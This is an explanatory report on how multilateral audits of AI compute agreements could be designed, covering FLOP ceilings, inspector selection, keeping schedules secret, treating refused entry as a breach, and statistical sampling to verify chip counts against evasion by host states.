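# Designing multilateral audits for AI compute agreements: schedules, notice, and how both are evaded

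## What a compute agreement limits and what an audit can check

In a compute agreement, states limit the computing power ("compute") that anyone under their jurisdiction may use to build or run AI systems. No agreement between states yet limits compute or provides for audits of data centres. Several groups have drafted one, and all the drafts face the problem that the United States and China, which lead in AI, would not trust each other's claims of compliance. Each would want to inspect the other's data centres. An audit is such an inspection, and it is multilateral when several states, or a body they set up together, carry it out under common rules.

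### Chips, training runs and FLOP

Large AI systems run on AI accelerators, specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts commonly measure other chips against Nvidia's H100, in "H100-equivalents". Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, which provide the large amounts of power and cooling the chips need. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

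The chips are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. For a leading model, this takes a great many chips and weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chip can do either, so an auditor cannot tell which is happening just from seeing that the chips are busy.

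Most drafts limit training and set the limit in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four name a ceiling. Scher and colleagues (2025) set the lowest, 10^24 FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25. Aguirre chose 10^27, as did Miotti and colleagues.

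That is a thousandfold spread, and rough arithmetic shows how much it matters to an inspector. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a well-run job gets 40% of that and the work spreads perfectly over all the chips, which in practice it never quite does.

| Ceiling on one training run | Time to reach it with 1,000 H100s | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s |
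|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about a month | about 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 9 months | about 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 80 years | about 9 months |

A very large data centre could exceed the lowest ceiling in an afternoon, so an inspector who came every month would have to reconstruct the breach from records. The same data centre would need most of a year to exceed the highest ceiling, which means the inspector could catch the run while it was still under way.

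A low ceiling also means the rules must cover small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the separate limit their draft sets for post-training (further training of an existing model).

### Why hardware and not software

A finished model is a file that its owner can copy to a drive and carry out of the building without changing anything inside the building. Reading the file doesn't help an auditor much either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in *Verification of Frontier AI* that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to reliably prove anything to another party.

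Chips are a better target for inspection, and the board gave several reasons. Training a leading model takes a great many of them, and the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large, power-hungry buildings, and their speed and memory are measurable. A state can withhold chips, as export controls already show, but it can hardly withhold a published algorithm. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification system needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

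Inspectors measure compute as a proxy for how capable the resulting systems are, which is what the parties care about. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that developers may be improving training efficiency at least tenfold a year. If that is roughly right, a fixed ceiling in FLOP limits capability less each year, and the parties have to keep lowering it, which brings more and smaller sites under inspection.

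A second way around an agreement is to rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN board warned. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both already use large amounts of compute in third countries, which a purely bilateral audit would miss unless the host countries joined.

### Three problems, and the one that a schedule addresses

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under control. They break this into three problems.

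**Keeping monitored chips within the rules.** Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods, at least in combination, can prevent every monitored facility from violating the agreement. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also have tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and they could rerun samples of the work that the operator declared. If doubt remained, the operator would switch the hardware off and the inspectors would verify that it stayed off. In the worst case, the whole facility would be shut down, which is possible from a single point because the chips are in one building.

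**Bringing new chips under monitoring.** This requires tracking every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Such tracking is plausible because few companies control the key steps in the supply chain. TSMC dominates manufacturing and advanced packaging, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, the parties could in principle stop production.

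**Finding hidden chips.** Owners may never report some of the chips that already exist. A declared site is a data centre that a party has reported to the other parties or to the inspecting body. An undeclared site is one that holds covered chips but that nobody has reported. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first problem to become unmanageable as ceilings fall, because satellites can reliably identify only sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

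An audit schedule, meaning a plan of who visits which site and when, addresses almost entirely the first problem. It helps somewhat with the second, since inspectors can check that chips shipped to a data centre arrived and are still there. It does nothing by itself about the third, because inspectors can't schedule a visit to a site they don't know about. Better inspections at declared sites also give a cheating party more reason to do its forbidden work elsewhere. The main way to counter this is to work on the second problem. If the parties track every new chip, a hidden site can use only chips that existed before the agreement, so the parties need to search for hidden sites only in the agreement's first years.

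Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They treat the three problems as technical and assume that the solutions will be carried out. Audit designers have to assume instead that the host of an inspection may be breaking the rules.

### Kinds of inspection

Seven of the eight proposals compared include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and five include tamper-proof cameras. These terms come from older arms control.

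A *routine inspection* is a visit to a declared site that does not require suspicion of a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. On routine inspections, its inspectors visit declared reactors and fuel plants to compare the material there with the operator's records.

In an *unannounced inspection*, the site gets no warning before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows the agency to make a portion of its routine inspections unannounced. The term describes how much notice the site gets, not why the inspectors came, so a visit can be both routine and unannounced.

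A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, made because another party suspects a violation there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one on another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

With *permanent monitoring*, people or instruments stay at the site. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left through its gate.

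For data centres, the choice among these depends partly on which technology is ready. Visits by people need no new chips. Chips that could securely attest to their own workload would make many of those visits unnecessary, but the UN board estimated that sophisticated versions would take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute. The experts it cites disagree widely about versions strong enough for use between states. Optimists think these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think they are impossible.

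### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to talk. In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence") and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both in its own words. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

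VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working by mid-November and that officials were planning talks on how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. None of these steps limits compute or gives anyone access to a data centre.

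Washington does not seem eager for it either. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any global scheme of control (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An inspectorate with a right to enter American data centres would presumably count as such a scheme.

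The push comes more from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one count and more than 1,300 in a later count by IFP. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They expect AI systems to take over AI research before long and fear that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" that progress, but they do not ask for a slowdown now or mention chips or inspections. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI at some point, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

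Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models now. His plan includes trying to coordinate with China in four steps, the last of which is a full pause.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Dodge, a scholar of arms control, and Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, reject the whole project. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), which the National Institute for Public Policy published, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. A missile is a missile. One AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a phishing campaign at noon and help design a protein in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". What states really compete over, they argue, is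 chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, with their editing.)

Dodge and Hochberg are right about uses, since visits to data centres would not be enough to verify an agreement that allowed legal briefs and forbade phishing. But the drafts above mostly limit the number of chips and the size of training runs, and the versatility of a finished model does not make the chips that trained it harder to count. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced hardware through strict export controls, which also requires enforcers to know where the chips go.

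The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. A data centre that is training an AI's successor looks from outside exactly like one that is answering users' questions. The Cold War's SALT agreements, by contrast, capped missiles, which a satellite can count, and the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from afar.

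Training and inference look alike from outside a data centre, so IFP proposes measuring from inside. Training tends to draw more power than inference, with large synchronised peaks, so even a simple meter on the supply line might tell them apart. IFP concedes that nobody knows whether this would work if an operator deliberately disguised one as the other. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results, without needing to check all of it. Neither method measures how fast AI improves itself, so a designer who wants an auditable limit would do better to limit chips and training runs.

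Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to its exact terms, and they cite a long record of Soviet violations. They also fear that a dishonest party would learn more from inspections about the other side's systems than it revealed about its own. IFP draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear matters through methods that required no trust. The expectation of cheating is a good reason to use inspectors rather than rely on self-reports, provided the inspectors can do their work without taking secrets.

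The sceptics' best historical case is instead Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other parties knew about it. Detection worked, but those governments lacked the will to act, and no inspection schedule would have given them that will.

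## Choosing who inspects, who knows the schedule and who judges the findings

Arms control treaties have used three kinds of inspector. The parties can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. They can set up a new organisation with its own staff, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Or they can give the job to an existing organisation, as the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

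No existing organisation is ready to inspect AI data centres. The IAEA has the scale, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari). But its expertise is in nuclear material, and no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, as Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA the extra duty and want a new body modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves private industry.

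Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes a new agency, but one that grows out of the national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models. Trained staff would be available early, although trial inspections of data centres come only in the last of the plan's five phases. The agency would monitor companies and sites directly. Belfield contrasts it with a rival proposal for a body that certifies whole countries. That body would need far fewer inspectors, but each government would inspect its own companies, and the United States and China would hardly accept that from each other.

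An international body may be admitted where a rival's inspectors would be refused. It is hard to imagine Taiwan, the home of TSMC, admitting inspectors sent by Beijing. But Taiwan admits the IAEA under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) suggests a similar arrangement for compute.

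Even so, the detailed plans for AI give the central role to the two rivals' own inspectors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side could withhold it. An international secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the rest of the work. In 2026 a research group called the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese deal to slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres that both countries audit.

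Mutual inspection suits two parties, but if ten states all inspected one another, they would need 90 separate arrangements for sending inspectors. A state's inspectors also mainly convince their own government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that other governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

### What the Uppsala counts show

The best numbers on past practice come from Uppsala University, where the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. In April 2026 more than 20 teams spent two days analysing its data online. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, looked at 99 "verified compliance mechanisms", meaning treaty provisions under which someone checks what a party is doing. They found these in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues give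 33 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms.) Converted from percentages where necessary, the counts are:

| Who carries out the check | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 (10 by a body the treaty created, 8 by an outside organisation) |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

The parties inspect each other in 95% of the bilateral mechanisms, while institutions run 47% of the multilateral ones. Institutions run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues add that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while parties that inspect each other get a closer look at particular items.

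These are counts of what states agreed to on paper, useful for showing a negotiator what other governments have accepted. Even in multilateral treaties, the parties do slightly more than half of the checking themselves. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because two governments that distrust each other have an obvious reason to send their own people. Several of the bilateral treaties are also between the same two governments, so the 99 mechanisms in some 31 agreements are not 99 independent decisions.

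The counts also don't measure how often provisions were used or what they achieved. A provision that inspectors used every month counts the same as one that went unused for decades, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection. The counts also exclude agreements without any verification, which make up about three-quarters of the database. Some findings depend on how the researchers classified the clauses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses against interfering with another state's satellites and other intelligence tools are in bilateral treaties, but Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is multilateral.

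*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores each agreement's verification from 0 to 100. Three US–Soviet or US–Russian treaties scored highest: START I with 59, New START with 57 and the intermediate-range missile treaty with 54. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth with 49. The paper concludes that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. However, Wan, Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and they gave less weight to features such as the inspectors' independence, on which an institution would do well. The Iran deal was itself multilateral, and the IAEA carried out the inspections.

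Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the motive and the means to demand strict checks from each other. The United States and China fit that description better than the members of a 190-country treaty do. This supports having the two inspect each other, with an international body to cover other countries. But the argument concerns what the two might sign, and it is little evidence of whether the inspectors would catch anyone cheating.

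### Finding and keeping inspectors

Whichever model the parties choose, they have to hire people who understand AI hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector could therefore earn at least about four times as much by joining a company on the inspection list, which creates a conflict of interest even if nobody offers a bribe.

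The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids inspectors from doing private work for profit in the country they are inspecting. It doesn't cover a job that a company might offer two years later in return for a favorable inspection. Banning inspectors from working for inspected companies for some years after they leave the agency would prevent this, but it would also make inspection work less attractive, so the agency would have to compensate inspectors for the restriction.

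The agency could probably afford to pay its inspectors $1 million a year each. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many would cost $100 million a year, enough to buy roughly 3,200 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Data centre technicians can do most of the work, such as counting servers, checking seals and reading power meters. The agency needs top engineers mainly to judge whether a job running on the chips is what the operator declared.

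Tenure limits reduce the risk that inspectors grow too friendly with hosts they meet year after year. In AI, they also bring in people with recent experience, which matters when the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the OPCW's seven-year limit already drives away expertise. An agency could get much of the benefit of a limit by rotating inspectors between countries and sending them back for training, without dismissing the ones who know the sites best.

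Scher and colleagues want a strict agreement that bans much of the research advanced AI depends on, and they recognise that this could put experts out of work. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects. Some displaced AI researchers would make excellent inspectors, though others might hope for the agreement to collapse so that they could return to their old jobs.

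Nationality rules would further limit the supply of qualified inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China, the same rule would exclude people from the two countries that lead in AI. An international body would need to recruit and train experts from other countries well before the first dispute.

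### How a planned visit can leak or stall

Suppose a planner picks a declared data centre for a visit next Tuesday. Other people then have to approve the visit, issue travel documents, clear a flight and take the team to the site. Any of them might reveal the date or find a reason to postpone the visit.

The choice of site is easiest to keep secret if very few people know it. A planning cell of three or four people could withhold the site's name even from the inspectors until they are travelling. Inspectors could prepare for several sites and carry the same equipment every time, so that nobody can infer the destination from their training or luggage. Planners should not be nationals of the country being inspected. In an international secretariat this takes deliberate effort, because the staff come from the member states and some may report to their governments.

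The draft by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can make its own assessment. Read literally, the rule would cover next week's inspection plan, so it needs an exception for visits that have not yet happened.

Requiring approval for visits creates a similar problem, since a government that can veto a visit must hear about it beforehand. In the same draft, the United States and China sit on a two-member Executive Council, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. If the veto covers individual visits, China would learn of every visit to a Chinese data centre in time to stop it. The Council could instead approve the rules and the yearly number of routine visits, and leave the sites and dates to the planners.

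If members must have a say on individual visits, it matters whether a vote is needed to start a visit or to stop it. Scher and colleagues require both Council members to agree before a challenge inspection can begin. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused state needs many allies to block one. The initial request under the Convention must name the country and the type of site, but not the location. The Executive Council learns the location at the same time as the accused state.

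A visa application can also reveal the date of an inspection if it covers one inspector for one week. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring members to approve inspectors and issue their visas in advance. The secretariat sends every member a list of proposed inspectors, and anyone a member does not reject within 30 days counts as accepted. The member must then give the accepted inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. Once a member receives notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from that inspection team.

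A host could still object to inspectors after every thorough visit until only lenient ones remained on the list. It can object to an accepted inspector at any time without giving a reason, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. The convention requires members to accept enough inspectors to allow rotation, and the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council if they do not. A compute agreement could also limit the number of objections each party can make per year.

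Flights are harder to hide. Inspectors who use a chartered plane have a standing diplomatic clearance number, so they need no new permission to enter the host's airspace. But they must send the host a flight plan at least six hours before the plane leaves its last stop outside the country. The arrival airport can also reveal which region they are heading for. The convention requires members to designate enough points of entry that inspectors can reach any site from at least one of them within 12 hours. A team that always lands at an airport near many data centres reveals less than one that lands near the only large data centre in a province.

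After that, the host has control of the journey. Its officials may check the inspectors' equipment at the airport, provide the transport, accompany the team and brief it at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts a limit on most of this:

- The host must acknowledge the notice within one hour.
- It must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing.
- The briefing may last no more than three hours.
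- Escorts may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

In challenge inspections, the team may also use its own location-finding equipment to confirm that the host has brought it to the right place. Fixed limits make a delay easy to prove, even when the host has an explanation.

### Who writes the report and who votes on it

Inspectors write the first account of what they found, and the host can influence it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host's officials to sit in on interviews with staff and object to questions they consider irrelevant. It also gives the inspectors' papers the same protection as a diplomat's and lets them send coded messages to headquarters throughout the visit, so they can report early findings before anyone has had time to pressure them.

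Evidence is harder to handle in a data centre. Scher and colleagues forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, which protects the owner's secrets. But if the owner later disputes the report, the inspectors may have only their own word to support it. The parties could keep a copy of the disputed data on site, in a locked container that neither side can open alone.

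The head of the agency may be easier to influence than the inspectors. In the same draft, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and may renew the appointment once. Both Council members must agree to the renewal, so either can pressure the Director-General by threatening to refuse a second term. A single, longer term would remove this source of pressure.

The draft is weakest at the last step, the vote on whether a party has violated the agreement. The Executive Council decides this by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are the only members, neither can be found in violation unless it votes against itself. The procedure could work against a third country that both distrust, but it could not settle a dispute between the two of them, which is what the agreement mainly exists to prevent.

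Taking the vote away from the accused does not solve this, because with two members the accuser would be the only judge. Adding members would give others the deciding vote, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, doubts that either country would allow that. Its main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In one example from the plan, a Chinese company finds a new training method in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. One of Plan A's creators replied that even this would be better than the present, because each side would at least know what the other was doing, and invited critics to propose something better.

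In a more modest design, inspectors would report only facts, and could do so without a vote. They might report that they counted 9,400 chips where the operator had declared 10,000, or that they waited outside for 19 hours. Each government would receive the report at the same moment and draw its own conclusion. There would be no official ruling, but the rival governments wouldn't accept one anyway. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach, leaving each side to judge the other's compliance.

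### How people explain evidence away

Even an undisputed fact needs someone to interpret it. If 600 chips are missing, an official may conclude that a clerk made a mistake or that someone has moved them to a secret project. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay published in July 2026, argues that this is the weakest point of the AI Futures Project's plan. (The author wrote it with the help of several AI systems and says that every claim about the plan was checked against the original.)

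The essay grants that Plan A handles countable things well. The parties count chips, install monitoring devices in each other's data centres and place their newest computers where the other side can reach them, so a party that breaks the deal can expect to lose them. But Plan A's appendix on how things could go wrong mostly describes human failures. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate the risks of projects they want to succeed, and a leader decides to push ahead and challenges other countries to respond. In many of these scenarios, the monitoring works but the people in charge find reasons to ignore it.

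Plan A relies on incentives rather than on officials' honesty. According to the essay, the threat to each side's computers makes deliberate cheating unprofitable, but it does less about officials who sincerely talk themselves into the convenient interpretation. That seems right, and the threat may even make this problem worse. If admitting a violation means destroying billions of dollars' worth of computers on both sides, an official has a strong reason to hope that the clerk made a mistake.

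*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares AI agreements with nuclear deterrence, which benefits from an unmistakable signal. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. A warning about AI would more likely come from experts who disagree. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling such a system "trustless", since the parties must still trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes.

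The essay proposes a code of conduct for the people who read the evidence, including presidents and company heads. Its most important commitments are to tell the truth even when it hurts their own interests, to take responsibility for the results of their actions and to repair the harm they cause. The essay explicitly does not ask for another treaty, audit or institution. Nobody would enforce the code, so an official under pressure to overlook 600 missing chips would probably ignore it.

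Reducing the number of judgements officials must make under pressure would help more. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They might agree, for example, that a shortfall of more than 1% of declared chips triggers a full recount within a week, whatever the explanation. Choosing the 1% threshold is still a political decision about how much doubt to accept, but the parties would make it before knowing whom it would embarrass.

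### Making refusal a finding

Refused entry is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a host that is complying with the agreement may still refuse inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets. It is also the evidence for which a rule set in advance could change behaviour most.

A simple model shows why. Let *R* be what a host loses by refusing a visit, and *S* what it loses in ordinary secrets by allowing one. If the host is cheating, a visit will expose this with probability *p*, and the host then loses *F*. An honest host therefore refuses when *R* is less than *S*, while a cheating host refuses when *R* is less than *S* + *pF*.

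When the penalty for refusing an inspection, *R*, is close to zero, honest parties and cheats both refuse, so a refusal is very weak evidence of cheating. This is roughly the situation if any penalty needs a vote that the refusing party can block. When *R* is greater than what an honest party would lose by being inspected but less than what a cheat would lose, only cheats refuse, so a refusal is strong evidence. When *R* is greater than both losses, everyone admits the inspectors.

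The parties can therefore make the consequences of refusing more serious, or lower *S* through managed access, rules that let the host hide secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. They can also do both. The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges a host that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way.

Real hosts are less predictable than this, so a refusal would still fall short of proof. Suppose that 10% of suspected sites are really in violation, that cheats refuse 80% of the time, and that honest hosts refuse 5% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 64%. If honest hosts refuse 20% of the time, it rises only to 31%. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.)

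For this reason, the rule should treat refusal as a breach in itself, not as proof of a secret training run. Inspectors would only have to record that they had not been let in by the deadline. A fixed consequence would follow, most naturally shutting off the chips at the site until the inspectors get in. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Their draft also allows the technical body to refuse permission for a training run if the developer does not provide enough access to its data.

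This would reverse who gains from delay. If a vote is required before any action, a cheating host can keep training while diplomats argue. If the chips are already off, the host loses a day of computing for every day of argument. But under the current draft, either Council member could veto the technical body's decision and keep its own chips running. The shutdown would therefore have to take effect automatically, with no single member able to veto it.

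An automatic penalty could also be abused. An inspecting state could try to shut down a competitor's data centre by making impossible demands or claiming that it received inadequate access. To limit this, the penalty could apply only if the host failed to allow entry within the agreed time or any of a short list of agreed checks, and the chips could come back on as soon as the team leader confirmed that these had taken place. The rule could also let a host cite a fire or a power failure as a reason for delay, provided it let the inspectors watch the exits in the meantime.

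A government might refuse entry and also leave the chips running. The agreement could not physically prevent this, but within days the other parties would have a record of two breaches, neither of which would depend on how an expert interpreted a log file.

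## Counting the chips and proving they are real

Once inside a data centre, inspectors have to establish what is there. Their findings become the baseline for every later visit, so a host that gets a false baseline accepted can pass honest inspections for years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology way to verify chip counts. Countries report where their AI chips are, inspectors check that a random sample of those chips is present, and cameras watch the chips if visits are too rare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Physical inspection is the only verification method in the top category, "currently deployable", but it takes many people and they cannot watch a site all the time.

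### The declaration and the floor plan

Before the first visit, the host declares its sites and the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart want owners to enter every AI chip in a central registry and to update the entry whenever the chip is sold. They think the registry could be ready in less than a year. A useful entry would give the chip's model, serial number and exact position, because an inspector can check "rack 14, server 3" far more easily than "about 40,000 chips". To decide which chips count, Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls, which cover a chip's performance, its performance for its size and whether the maker sells it for data centres.

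The inspectors also need a total that doesn't come from the host. Millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally, but few companies make them, and those companies know what they sold. If manufacturers sold a country 1.2 million chips and it declares 1 million, the other 200,000 still have to be accounted for. Ansari adds that customs data can reveal unusual flows through third countries.

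On arrival, the inspectors compare the declaration with the building. The host gives them a floor plan showing every room, loading dock and power feed, and they walk through the whole building, including the rooms marked as offices or storage. Power use gives a rough check on the declared chip count. If the host declares only 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, but the building draws 30, it must contain a lot of other equipment. A building with too little power for its declared chips is just as suspicious, because the chips may be running elsewhere.

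### The count and the sample

AI servers commonly hold eight accelerator chips, so a site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers. A team can count the servers by walking the rows, but opening and testing them all would take months. The inspectors therefore count every server and test a random sample.

Let *p* be the share of chips that are false or missing, *κ* the chance that the test exposes such a chip when the inspectors pick it, and *n* the number of chips they test. A single test finds a problem with probability *pκ* and misses with probability 1 − *pκ*. The chance that all *n* tests miss is (1 − *pκ*)^*n*, so the detection probability is

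1 − (1 − *pκ*)^*n*

| Share false or missing (*p*) | Chance that the test exposes one (*κ*) | Detection probability with 300 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 26% | 2,995 |
| Any | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

As a rule of thumb, 95% takes about 3 divided by *pκ* tests. The size of the site hardly matters. (At small sites the odds are slightly better than the formula gives, because inspectors never test the same chip twice. With 10 false chips among 1,000, a sample of 300 finds at least one 97% of the time.)

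But the parties care more about the number of missing chips than the share. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips. Those chips could reach the lowest proposed ceiling in about a month, and even 100 could reach it within a year. Under the highest ceiling, 1,000 missing chips would hardly justify a search. The sample size should therefore depend on the ceiling, and a strict agreement needs much larger samples than a loose one.

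A host gains nothing by spreading its theft across sites as long as the inspectors sample every site. Suppose it removes 1,000 chips, taking 100 from each of ten sites that hold 100,000 each. Inspectors who ran 300 tests at only one site would find the gap 26% of the time, but if they ran 300 at each of the ten sites, they would find it 95% of the time.

How the inspectors spread their own tests matters more. A host that cheats will probably replace whole servers, in which case testing all eight chips in a server reveals little more than testing one. If 1% of the servers are fake, testing one chip in each of 300 servers finds a fake 95% of the time. Testing all eight chips in each of 38 servers takes about as many tests but finds a fake only 32% of the time.

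If a pair of inspectors needed 20 minutes per server, five pairs could test 300 servers in two and a half working days, but 3,000 servers would take them five weeks.

### Telling a working chip from a replica

A larger sample helps only if the test can expose a false chip. If the host has forged the labels and the inspectors only read labels, *κ* is zero, and even checking every label in the building would not reveal a false chip.

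A better identity check uses the chip's electronics. Nvidia fuses a secret cryptographic key into each H100 during manufacture. Inspectors can send the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that key could produce. Scher and Thiergart warn that outsiders don't know how well the H100 protects its key. A state that extracted the key could load it into another device, which would then pass as the original chip. Ansari discusses a possible alternative that identifies each chip by tiny manufacturing irregularities, but this still needs research.

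The inspectors should therefore also test the chip by running a calculation on it. They would first disconnect the server from the outside network so that the host cannot pass the problem to a real chip in another building. They would then run the calculation on numbers they choose on the spot, check the answers, and measure the time and power it takes. A server with eight H100s should draw roughly 8 kilowatts. Checking the answers would expose a heater placed in a server case to imitate the power draw, and timing the calculation would expose an older chip, which could produce the right answers but would take too long.

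A working test interrupts paying customers, so the operator will reasonably ask for time to move their jobs off the chosen server. The operator could use that time to swap the server, so an inspector should keep it in sight from selection until the test ends.

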